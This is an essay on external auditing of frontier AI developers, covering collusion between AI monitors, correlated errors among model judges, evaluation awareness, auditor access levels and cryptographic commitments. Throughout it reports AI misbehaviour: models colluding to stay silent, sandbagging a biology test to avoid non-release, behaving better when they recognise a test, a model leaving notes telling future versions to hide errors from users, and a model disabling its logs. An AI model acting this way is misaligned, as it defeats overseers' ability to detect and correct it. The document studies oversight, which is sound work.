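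Two AI systems could collude without sharing a goal. Suppose each wants to use the world's resources for an unrelated purpose. If they inform on each other, people shut both down. If both keep quiet, each has an even chance of ending up in control. If control is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, silence is worth 0.5 to each system and informing is worth 0. Silence stops being the better choice only if each system considers the other's victory as bad as its own would be good, which makes the gamble worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. That would require the systems to have exactly opposite goals, and nobody knows how to train them that way.

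This calculation assumes that a system that reports the others is shut down along with them. If people keep using it instead, staying silent becomes risky for each system, because another may report first. Drexler's proposal is largely an attempt to create that risk. He accepts that collusion is possible and lists conditions that make it easier or harder.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
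|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It succeeds even if some members defect | A single defector ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | They have different histories and opposing objectives |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows only through a few limited channels |
| Similar decisions recur and the systems see one another's choices | Each decision stands alone and the systems see little |
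| The systems all know that these conditions hold | The systems lack such knowledge |

The number of systems matters most when a single report is enough to expose misbehavior. Suppose each system fails to report 95% of the misbehavior it sees in another. If the systems act independently, two will both fail to report it 90% of the time, but twenty will all fail only 36% of the time. Twenty copies of one model would probably act alike, so the figure would be close to 95% again.

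Drexler argues that good engineering leads to the right-hand column anyway. For example, varied reviewers catch more errors, and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives more stable results. That was a reasonable expectation for the question-answering systems he had in mind, but it fits today's agents less well. They work for long periods, keep notes and pass messages to other agents, because customers find those abilities useful. Only a few companies make the strongest models, so a group drawn from those models would also be small.

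Some people accept Drexler's argument that large, carefully designed groups of AI systems can avoid collusion, but reject it for two systems with few restrictions, as in a simple debate. They expect that two such systems will almost certainly collude as they become more capable. This matters to outside auditors because the cheapest check based on rivalry is using a single rival model to monitor the leader.

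Defenders of the balance-of-power argument sometimes point out that prosecutors and defence lawyers mostly oppose each other in court as they should, even though they share a profession and deal with one another for years. Critics reply that lawyers could not get rid of everyone else even if they all worked together, and that most would not want to. Neither side has much evidence, since the dispute is about systems that don't exist yet.

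Honest systems might also lose. An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so even a defender that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail eventually. A rival model may also detect an attack too late for anyone to prevent the damage. Drexler proposes that defenders act first, while they still have more resources than any attacker, by using advanced AI to plan attacks in simulation and repair the weaknesses they find. He considers strong defences necessary anyway, because people could deliberately build a harmful system even if every responsible developer had solved alignment.

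### Do different models make different mistakes?

A group of checkers may fail because they share blind spots, even if none of them intends to deceive anyone. Researchers can already test this simpler kind of failure.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much combined safeguards depend on failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

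Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. If two monitors each miss a share m of bad cases, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2², or 4%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. With this correlation, the second monitor catches only 40% of what the first misses, instead of 80%.

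Adding a bad monitor can therefore catch more cases than adding a good one. If the second monitor misses half of all cases but errs independently of the first, the pair misses 10%, compared with 12% for two good but similar monitors. Dung and Mai argue similarly that a less reliable safety technique often deserves more research effort if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

Variety among monitors increases false alarms. Suppose two monitors each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, and an alert from either triggers a human review. If their false alarms are independent, 9.75% of harmless cases go to review, compared with about 7.4% if their false alarms correlate at 0.5.

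*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how alike models' mistakes are with a refined version of error consistency. Error consistency compares the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong with the share expected by chance given their accuracies. For two monitors that miss equally often, it equals the r in the formula above. The refined version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the models' confidence in each answer. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher scores mean that their mistakes are more alike.

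One study examined the mistakes that 130 models from a public leaderboard made on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions made the models only slightly more alike, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

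In a second experiment, nine models without an answer key judged answers that 39 models had written to 8,707 exam questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. A rival's model may therefore judge the leader's model leniently even if neither company wants it to.

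The same paper has a more encouraging result for weaker checkers. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from models with 1 to 3 billion, tuned for each task with other researchers' methods. Across 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and the gains were greater when the two models' mistakes were less alike. The larger models also correctly answered some questions that they got wrong when trained on the correct answers instead. So a smaller model can contain knowledge that a larger one lacks.

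Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more models with a simpler measure. They calculated how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% at random. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

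Having the same maker increased agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Sharing a base architecture increased it by 7.6 points on the first. These effects are small compared with the overall figures, so an auditor who buys a monitor from a different company removes only a little of the overlap. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these shared features.

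Kim and colleagues also found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. A judge rejects correct answers to questions it would get wrong and accepts mistakes it would make itself. A weaker model that checks the leader is therefore likely to make false accusations as well as miss faults. The false accusations could damage an auditor's credibility, because the developer can disprove them.

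Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each ranked the same job applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each employer had ranked them at random. This gap may overstate the models' shared errors, because many of the excluded applicants could have been unsuitable by any standard.

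None of these figures can be used directly in the formula as the correlation between two safety monitors, and the 0.5 in the example is an illustration. Kim and colleagues measured whether models give the same wrong answer, which is different from how often both are wrong. Both papers also rely on models now well behind the frontier, and most of their evidence comes from exam questions, whereas a monitor looks for misconduct in an agent's work.

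An auditor can measure how correlated two monitors' errors are. Suppose the auditor gives both monitors 200 records that contain known misconduct, and each misses 40. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same record about 8 times. If this happens 24 times, the correlation is 0.5, and the auditor should not count the second monitor as a fully independent check. Developers could help by publishing their models' answers to individual test questions alongside overall scores, as Goel and colleagues recommend.

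Lowering the correlation is harder. Using a different company, base model and model size helps somewhat. According to a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues, a radically different architecture may not be enough. They also found a stronger trend toward similar mistakes in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests this training is part of the cause. Combining different kinds of evidence is more promising. A monitor that reads text, a probe that reads activations and a person who can question staff are likely to fail for different reasons.

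Safeguards that differ technically can still share a weakness. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they could fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. One is that developers may be unwilling to spend money or sacrifice performance for safety. A company in a hurry can cut back all its internal safeguards at once. A monitor that someone else runs and pays for is less exposed to that decision, even if it uses the same model.

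### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the clearest example of rivals checking each other, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. Both published their results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

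Each company tested the other's models through the public API, which any paying software developer can use. Each also relaxed some external safety filters that would have blocked the tests, which gave the testers slightly more access than ordinary customers have. They tested only models that were already on sale. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that rely on a model's private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro because it didn't work with their tools.

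OpenAI seems to have seen more, since its report quotes Opus 4's reasoning. In one example, the reasoning identified an attempt to extract a password and explained why the model should reveal nothing, but the model then revealed the password. A tester who saw only the final answer would learn of the failure but not that the reasoning had identified the attack.

Anthropic used a version of Claude to play the user in more than a thousand long simulated conversations. It found concerning behaviour in every model, but nothing extreme. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than the testers expected, often when simply asked directly. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. In some conversations, models from both companies eventually encouraged users who appeared to have delusions. Overall, o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's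 best public models. The summary says the same of o4-mini, although the detailed findings list it among the models that did worse on many measures.

OpenAI's results were also mixed. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly better than o3 on one such test. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to attempts to get around their safety training. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates.

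Both companies acknowledge that these comparisons are rough. OpenAI's testers had developed some of the conversations by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude, so the test may miss weaknesses that only Claude has. Automatic grading also caused errors. Once OpenAI accounted for them on one of its tests, the Claude models caught up with o3.

The results on shared mistakes also cast doubt on the scoring, because Claude Opus 4 judged Anthropic's conversations, including its own. It usually did not see which model it was scoring, but hiding names cannot remove a bias that comes from similar judgement. Any such bias was too weak to put Claude on top, since o3 did so well. Still, a judge from a third company would have made the comparison more convincing.

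The exercise was more useful as a source of new tests than as a restraint. OpenAI said that Anthropic had tried unusual scenarios outside OpenAI's standard set, and Bowman and colleagues said they had learned about their own models' limitations from OpenAI's results. Both companies published unflattering findings about themselves and each other. But no release depended on the outcome, since the models were already public. It is also hard to credit the exercise with any particular change, because OpenAI had released GPT-5, whose improvements it pointed to, before the reports came out, and it said that Anthropic's criticisms mostly matched work it was already doing.

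It isn't clear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. OpenAI's report discusses how standard tools could make future rounds easier. But participation was voluntary, so a developer with a large lead could refuse another round, or agree to one only for models it had already released. Rivals also have a reason to go easy on each other, because a company that publishes a damaging report can expect one in return.

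### Does competition discipline the companies?

Rivals can restrain a leader without testing its models if they offer its customers an alternative. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. This suggests that no developer dominates through capability alone. A customer who dislikes the leader's conduct can expect another developer to release a comparable or better model within a couple of months.

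The count is less reassuring about the frontier developers as a group. Open-weight models trail by about four months on average, so a leading model will usually be overtaken by another closed model from one of a few companies. An auditor who needs access to closed models faces much the same restrictions whichever company is ahead. The count also leaves out unreleased models and longer-lasting advantages in computing power and distribution.

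Competition may improve products without making their developers more careful. Customers notice if a model is unreliable or refuses reasonable requests, and can switch to a rival. They are much less likely to notice weak security around an internal model, and may not care about a fault if the harm falls on someone else.

Frequent changes of lead can discourage caution. A developer that holds back a finished model for seven weeks of extra testing gives up about as much time as a typical leader spends in front. Only the developer loses that time, although everyone benefits from a safer release.

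Anthropic weakened its pause pledge under competitive pressure. The company had promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, but in February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

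There is a reasonable argument for making a pledge to pause apply only when a company has a significant lead. If a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the careless ones gain customers and influence, and the world may be no safer. But the pledge would rarely apply when competition is close. If the lead changes hands every seven weeks or so, no company may have a significant lead for long. The pledge would still constrain a company that was far ahead, which would lose the least by pausing.

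Competition can also reduce access to models. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought the popular AI coding tool Cursor, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. SpaceX makes the Grok models, so the purchase had made an OpenAI customer part of a rival. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of November 12, about eleven weeks after its announcement.

Cursor's users could still turn to other companies' models, so this case partly supports the view that competition limits any one supplier's power. It is more worrying for external checks, because OpenAI was prepared to withdraw access from a business over who owned it, and a rival's testers could lose access in the same way. An auditor that depends on several developers' models is safer than one that depends on a single supplier, but it would still need a contract or a law to guarantee access to the model under review.

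If a company would lose too much to competitors by pausing alone, developers could agree to pause together, but antitrust law makes that risky. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. The European Union has a similar rule, with an exception for agreements whose benefits meet strict conditions. A pact among frontier developers to delay their next models could look a lot like an agreement to limit output, whatever its purpose.

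Safety is a weak defence for agreements between competitors in American courts. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous, low-quality work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Competitors may not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to stop racing would be making a similar argument.

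The law allows each company to decide on its own to pause. Companies can also usually do safety research together, develop common testing standards, and examine each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, as long as they don't use the contact to coordinate prices or release dates. It is less certain how a court would treat a narrow agreement, such as one to withhold a dangerous capability until software makers have fixed the weaknesses it exposed. Companies may also jointly ask the government to impose a pause. A law requiring all of them to stop would mean that none had to rely on its rivals' promises.

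## What must an outside auditor be allowed to see?

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they had little more access than a paying customer. An auditor needs more access than that to find out which unreleased models a company's engineers are using, or what managers did about a bad result, and developers have reasons to resist giving it.

### From the public product to the company's files

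Anyone with an account can test the public product, and one example is enough to prove that it will write a working cyberattack on request. A refusal proves much less, because the tester can't tell whether the model is unable to write the attack or a filter blocked the request. The difference matters if someone steals the model or an employee uses the helpful-only version.

An auditor learns more from black-box access when safeguards are removed. The auditor still only sends inputs and reads outputs, but the developer switches off the filters and supplies the helpful-only version. This shows roughly how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed. But models sometimes sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, and the auditor can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model couldn't find the right one or held it back. Results also depend on what OpenAI calls the harness,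 the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. With a poor harness, the auditor may learn only that the model fails in that setup.

Reasoning traces, a model's written chain of thought, help an auditor tell mistakes from strategy. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* describes an early example from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that a high score in biology would prevent its release, and wrote several wrong answers. It then reasoned that this seemed to be a test of ethics and that it should answer correctly. An auditor who saw only the final answers would have missed this reasoning. But a model may work things out without writing them down, so a trace with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence of good behaviour.

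White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's parameters and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) made an early case for it, arguing that an auditor should understand why a model behaves as it does. With this access, an auditor can look for signs that the model recognises a test without mentioning it, or train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seemed missing appears. But the finished model contains no record of how it came to behave as it does, and its parameters don't show whether the company is running a different version elsewhere.

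An auditor can use training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) to trace how a model's behavior developed. If a model deceives users, these records can show whether the deception began after one faulty set of examples or grew gradually because many practice tasks rewarded it. They can't show whether anyone at the company noticed, or why training continued.

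To determine whether a company followed its own release rules, an auditor needs incident reports, release checklists, minutes of meetings and conversations with staff. Records of computing use can also reveal activity that nobody mentioned. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips around the clock for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours, but its records account for only 6 million. The missing 1.2 million might be idle time or bad bookkeeping, or they might have been used for an undisclosed model. Documents cannot establish how a model will behave in a situation that nobody has tested.

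### Three teams that succeeded and one that failed

The best-known experiment on how much access helps auditors is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a chatbot a secret aim and had four teams look for it. The aim concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human reviewers. The researchers made up 52 biases for the reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the chatbot on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and to keep quiet about doing so. The chatbot also exploited biases they had left out of this second stage, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

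The teams did not know the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the data, looked for interpretable patterns in the activations and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and did not find the aim.

This is limited evidence, because only one team lacked deeper access. The successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The data probably helped a great deal, because they included documents that described the biases outright. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, there would be no such documents to find.

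Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, argues that games like this one don't strongly support claims about real models. Anthropic, for example, concluded with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. That conclusion holds only if Anthropic's assessment would have found such tendencies. According to Redwood, METR's first Frontier Risk Report depends on similar assumptions, and current capability tests don't strongly support them either. Also, unlike players of a game, an auditor of a real model has to decide when to stop looking, because there may be nothing to find.

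### AI agents as auditors

Human teams are slow, so researchers increasingly have AI agents do the searching. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses three models: an auditor, a judge and the target being examined. A person writes a short instruction about what to look for. The auditor invents a scenario to fit it, then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. The judge reads the whole conversation and scores it.

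*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Petri to test for several faults, scoring each from 1 to 10. For harmful requests, 1 meant a clear refusal and 8 or more meant concrete help. The judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation, so further turns could raise the score but not lower it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, which risks the shared blind spots that Goel and colleagues measured.

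Invented scenarios are often unconvincing. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that the auditor model has to build a plausible setting from nothing, and that inconsistencies can reveal the test to the target. The paper's method instead has the target continue public recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic did something similar for its Mythos 5 model with internal sessions, which an outside auditor couldn't get without permission.

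The choice of auditing agent can also reverse an audit's conclusion. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri, which uses simulated tools, with an agent trained for auditing that tests the target in a live software environment. On a combined score for harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 13.0 under Petri and 82.1 under the trained agent. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model did not close the gap. A low score may therefore be due to a weak auditor rather than a safe model.

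None of these scores is a detection rate, which researchers can measure only on models with faults they already know about. Measuring false alarms requires models they know to be sound. Anthropic measured detection in July 2025, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, using the model with the secret aim. A single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents could use tools for reading the model's internals, so an outsider with black-box access should expect a lower rate. The figures are also more than a year old.

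False-alarm rates matter just as much, and they are harder to find. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 conversations, 10 of which contain misconduct. It catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990. The auditor receives 208 alerts, and about 200 of them are false.

Replacing the judge model with fixed rules causes other problems. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compares the labels from rule-based detectors with the records themselves. The rules could not represent one behaviour, an agent quietly replacing a faulty result, although it made up 10% to 85% of the relevant events. For one model, the answers to 8% of questions also switched between right and wrong in identical reruns, even on the setting that should make output most repeatable.

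An outside auditor also needs its own evaluation software, because a misaligned model could sabotage software that it helps to debug. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the software that evaluated them.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual. The easiest way to measure this awareness is to count how often a model's reasoning mentions a possible test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The rate varies a lot with the test. eWeek reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned an evaluation in 33% of runs on one version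 of Apollo's biology test.

Models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

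Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time, whereas the model mentioned a test only 0.8% of the time. According to Apollo, a newer Anthropic method that translates activations into sentences found signs of this awareness 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned a test. An auditor who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

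Anthropic went further and suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness, so that the models would treat the scenarios as real. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the models look better behaved than they were. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tool. It also wants them to have any other access that the developer's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

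Without that access, a clean result may mean very little. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour when it tested Opus 4.6 before release, but the model mentioned the test so often that Apollo did not think it had learned much about the model's alignment, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

A model's awareness of being tested is also hard to separate from its pursuit of a good score. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model refers to its reward, grade and score almost interchangeably. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models increases reward-seeking, even as visible misbehaviour falls. A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded could pass every test and still behave badly when it does not expect grading.

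### Harm before the final version

Everything so far assumes that there is a finished model to examine. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only the final version could not have caught incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." The account OpenAI has given since August supports Apollo's argument. The model that drove the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an auditor who waited for a release candidate would have had nothing to test. Agents had already found ways around their restrictions during training experiments that began in May and June.

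Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a fuller argument, about scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from its developer. A finished model that schemes can escape detection only if it never misbehaves badly when people can catch it and its reasoning is too obscure for them to work out what it would do at other times. An earlier checkpoint may be less careful, or its reasoning may be easier to follow. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had begun leaving notes for its future versions, advising them to hide errors from the user.

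Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test checkpoints, inspect the training data and review the developer's decisions during the run. Checkpoint tests can show when a tendency appeared. The data can show whether training rewarded it, which would be more worrying than an odd result in an artificial test. The data can also show whether the cause is one faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or a pressure across hundreds of practice tasks.

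The review of decisions helps an auditor judge how far to trust a model's written reasoning. Suppose a developer notices alarming reasoning in a checkpoint and trains the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after twenty such repairs the model may have learned to write reassuring reasoning without behaving any better. The final version will look clean, but an auditor with a log of the repairs would know to trust that appearance less.

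Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. If a model conceals its aims throughout training, checkpoints won't help. Apollo also plans to run such assessments itself, so it would benefit if the practice spread. But the Hugging Face case doesn't depend on any theory about scheming, and other organisations have moved in the same direction. UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals, including when a model in training passes the previous best. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups access to some checkpoints and training data, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

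### Four levels of assurance

Few audits will include every kind of access, so readers need to know how far to trust the ones that don't. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's unverified claims. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions with filters on or off, reasoning traces, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Well-hidden abilities, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
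| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, all relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
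| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion soon goes out of date and covers little of the company beyond the system tested. At AAL-2, auditors gather most of the evidence themselves but still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 conclusion is highly likely to be true, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the company would cheat whenever it could. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy such a sceptic. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms-control treaties and suggest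 it could one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

In the invented case of the model that turned off its logging, an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the story about the server fault. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's tests. The model disabled its logs in 30 of 200 runs, or 15%, so 20 reruns would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) of catching it at least once. This assumes the model behaves the same for the auditor as it did for the company.

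Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

One recommendation is to audit the whole company, which guards against several mistakes. An internal research model with wider permissions may lack the controls placed on the flagship chatbot. The company may add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit, making the finding out of date. A model that is safe in a chat window may do harm once the company connects it to other software and lets it work for hours. And even if the public product is secure, a thief could steal the model's parameters from a poorly protected server and run the model without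 any of its safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues would deal with later changes by attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version and filter settings, and automatically downgrading the finding when those conditions no longer hold. Experts don't yet agree on how large a change should trigger a new review.

### Cost, thin standards and secrecy

A few million dollars a year for audits is a modest sum for a frontier developer, but audits also take staff time and can delay a release. Brundage and colleagues argue that the level of auditing should match the risk, and that automation and reusable tools should reduce costs, though rising stakes may cancel out the savings. They want many companies to take part so that careful ones don't bear the expense alone. Delay may matter more than money where the median lead lasts about seven weeks. Apollo Research argues that checks on training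 avoid this delay because they can run while the model is being trained, whereas testing the finished model holds up its release.

Auditors have their own costs. One tester told Axios that his team would have to buy information about serious, unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether a model can exploit them. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. A frontier company replied that the model could look for flaws on the open internet instead.

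The objection about standards is harder to answer because, as Brundage and colleagues concede, auditors have no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Each step from a single model to a group of agents adds sources of variation. Without good criteria, an auditor can hold a company to a weak policy and truthfully report that it complied.

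Brundage and colleagues would draw audit criteria from regulations, international standards and the companies' own commitments, and use expert advice where these fall short. Auditors would choose their own tests, and could record their methods and criteria for success before seeing any results. Recording these in advance would make it harder to pick favourable findings, but it can't make up for tests that predict behaviour badly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious about outside assessments, saying they can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them.

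The need for secrecy is the objection most likely to limit auditors' access, and it has some merit. An audit that leaked a model's parameters could cause more harm than it prevented. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss safeguards for remote evaluations and stress that evaluators need protection as well as developers do. A developer that saw an auditor's private tests could train its next model to pass them.

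Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises or company devices, split sensitive material among team members, and face penalties for leaks. Companies already use similar arrangements when one examines another's books before a merger. Special hardware could eventually let auditors test a model without seeing its parameters, though trials so far have involved only small systems.

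Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as a better training method. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. This doesn't protect a short secret, because the auditor can't forget it, and a confidentiality agreement only lets the developer seek a penalty after a leak. Apollo suggests first giving auditors access to old training runs, whose secrets have lost much of their value, or to just the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

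A company could also use secrecy as an excuse to keep auditors away from damaging evidence. If the company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, with arbitration if the two sides disagree.

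## How can an auditor confirm claims without receiving company secrets?

An auditor with permission to examine a model still faces two problems. The developer won't hand over the model's parameters, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. And an auditor who works through the company's own systems can't tell whether the model being tested is the one the company uses. The developer could connect the auditor to a more cautious version, or edit a log before sharing it.

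A provider may secretly run a different model from the one it names, which researchers call model substitution. Customers face this risk too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a provider can save money by switching to a smaller model at busy times, compressing the parameters or cutting the reasoning effort, and that the customer sees only text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that hosted Moonshot's Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version in how the model used tools. Outsiders could make that comparison because K2 is an open-weight model, but they have no reference copy of a closed model, and the text alone is weak evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that text-only tests are poor at detecting compression, and that a provider can weaken statistical tests by substituting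 another model at random.

### Fingerprints that expose later changes

The least demanding remedy is a commitment, a short published string that ties the developer to one version of a file. The developer computes it with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file into a string of, say, 64 characters. Changing one parameter of a model gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. If the developer publishes the hash of the model it tested, an inspector can later hash the model on the company's servers and see whether the strings match, without taking the file away. Hashing takes very little computation and works for models of any size.

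A commitment should also hide what it covers. The hash of a model reveals nothing useful about the parameters, but a log entry that is either "passed" or "failed" is easy to guess from its hash, since anyone can hash both words and compare. The developer therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

A developer can publish a single hash that covers a whole log. It hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. To open one record out of a million, the developer reveals that record and about 20 other hashes, while the other 999,999 records stay private. The auditor then recomputes the final hash and checks that it matches the published one.

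A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed since the developer committed to it, but the record may already have been false. In the invented case of the model that turned off its logging, the developer could have committed to the false write-up, and every later check of the hash would succeed.

### Who draws the sample

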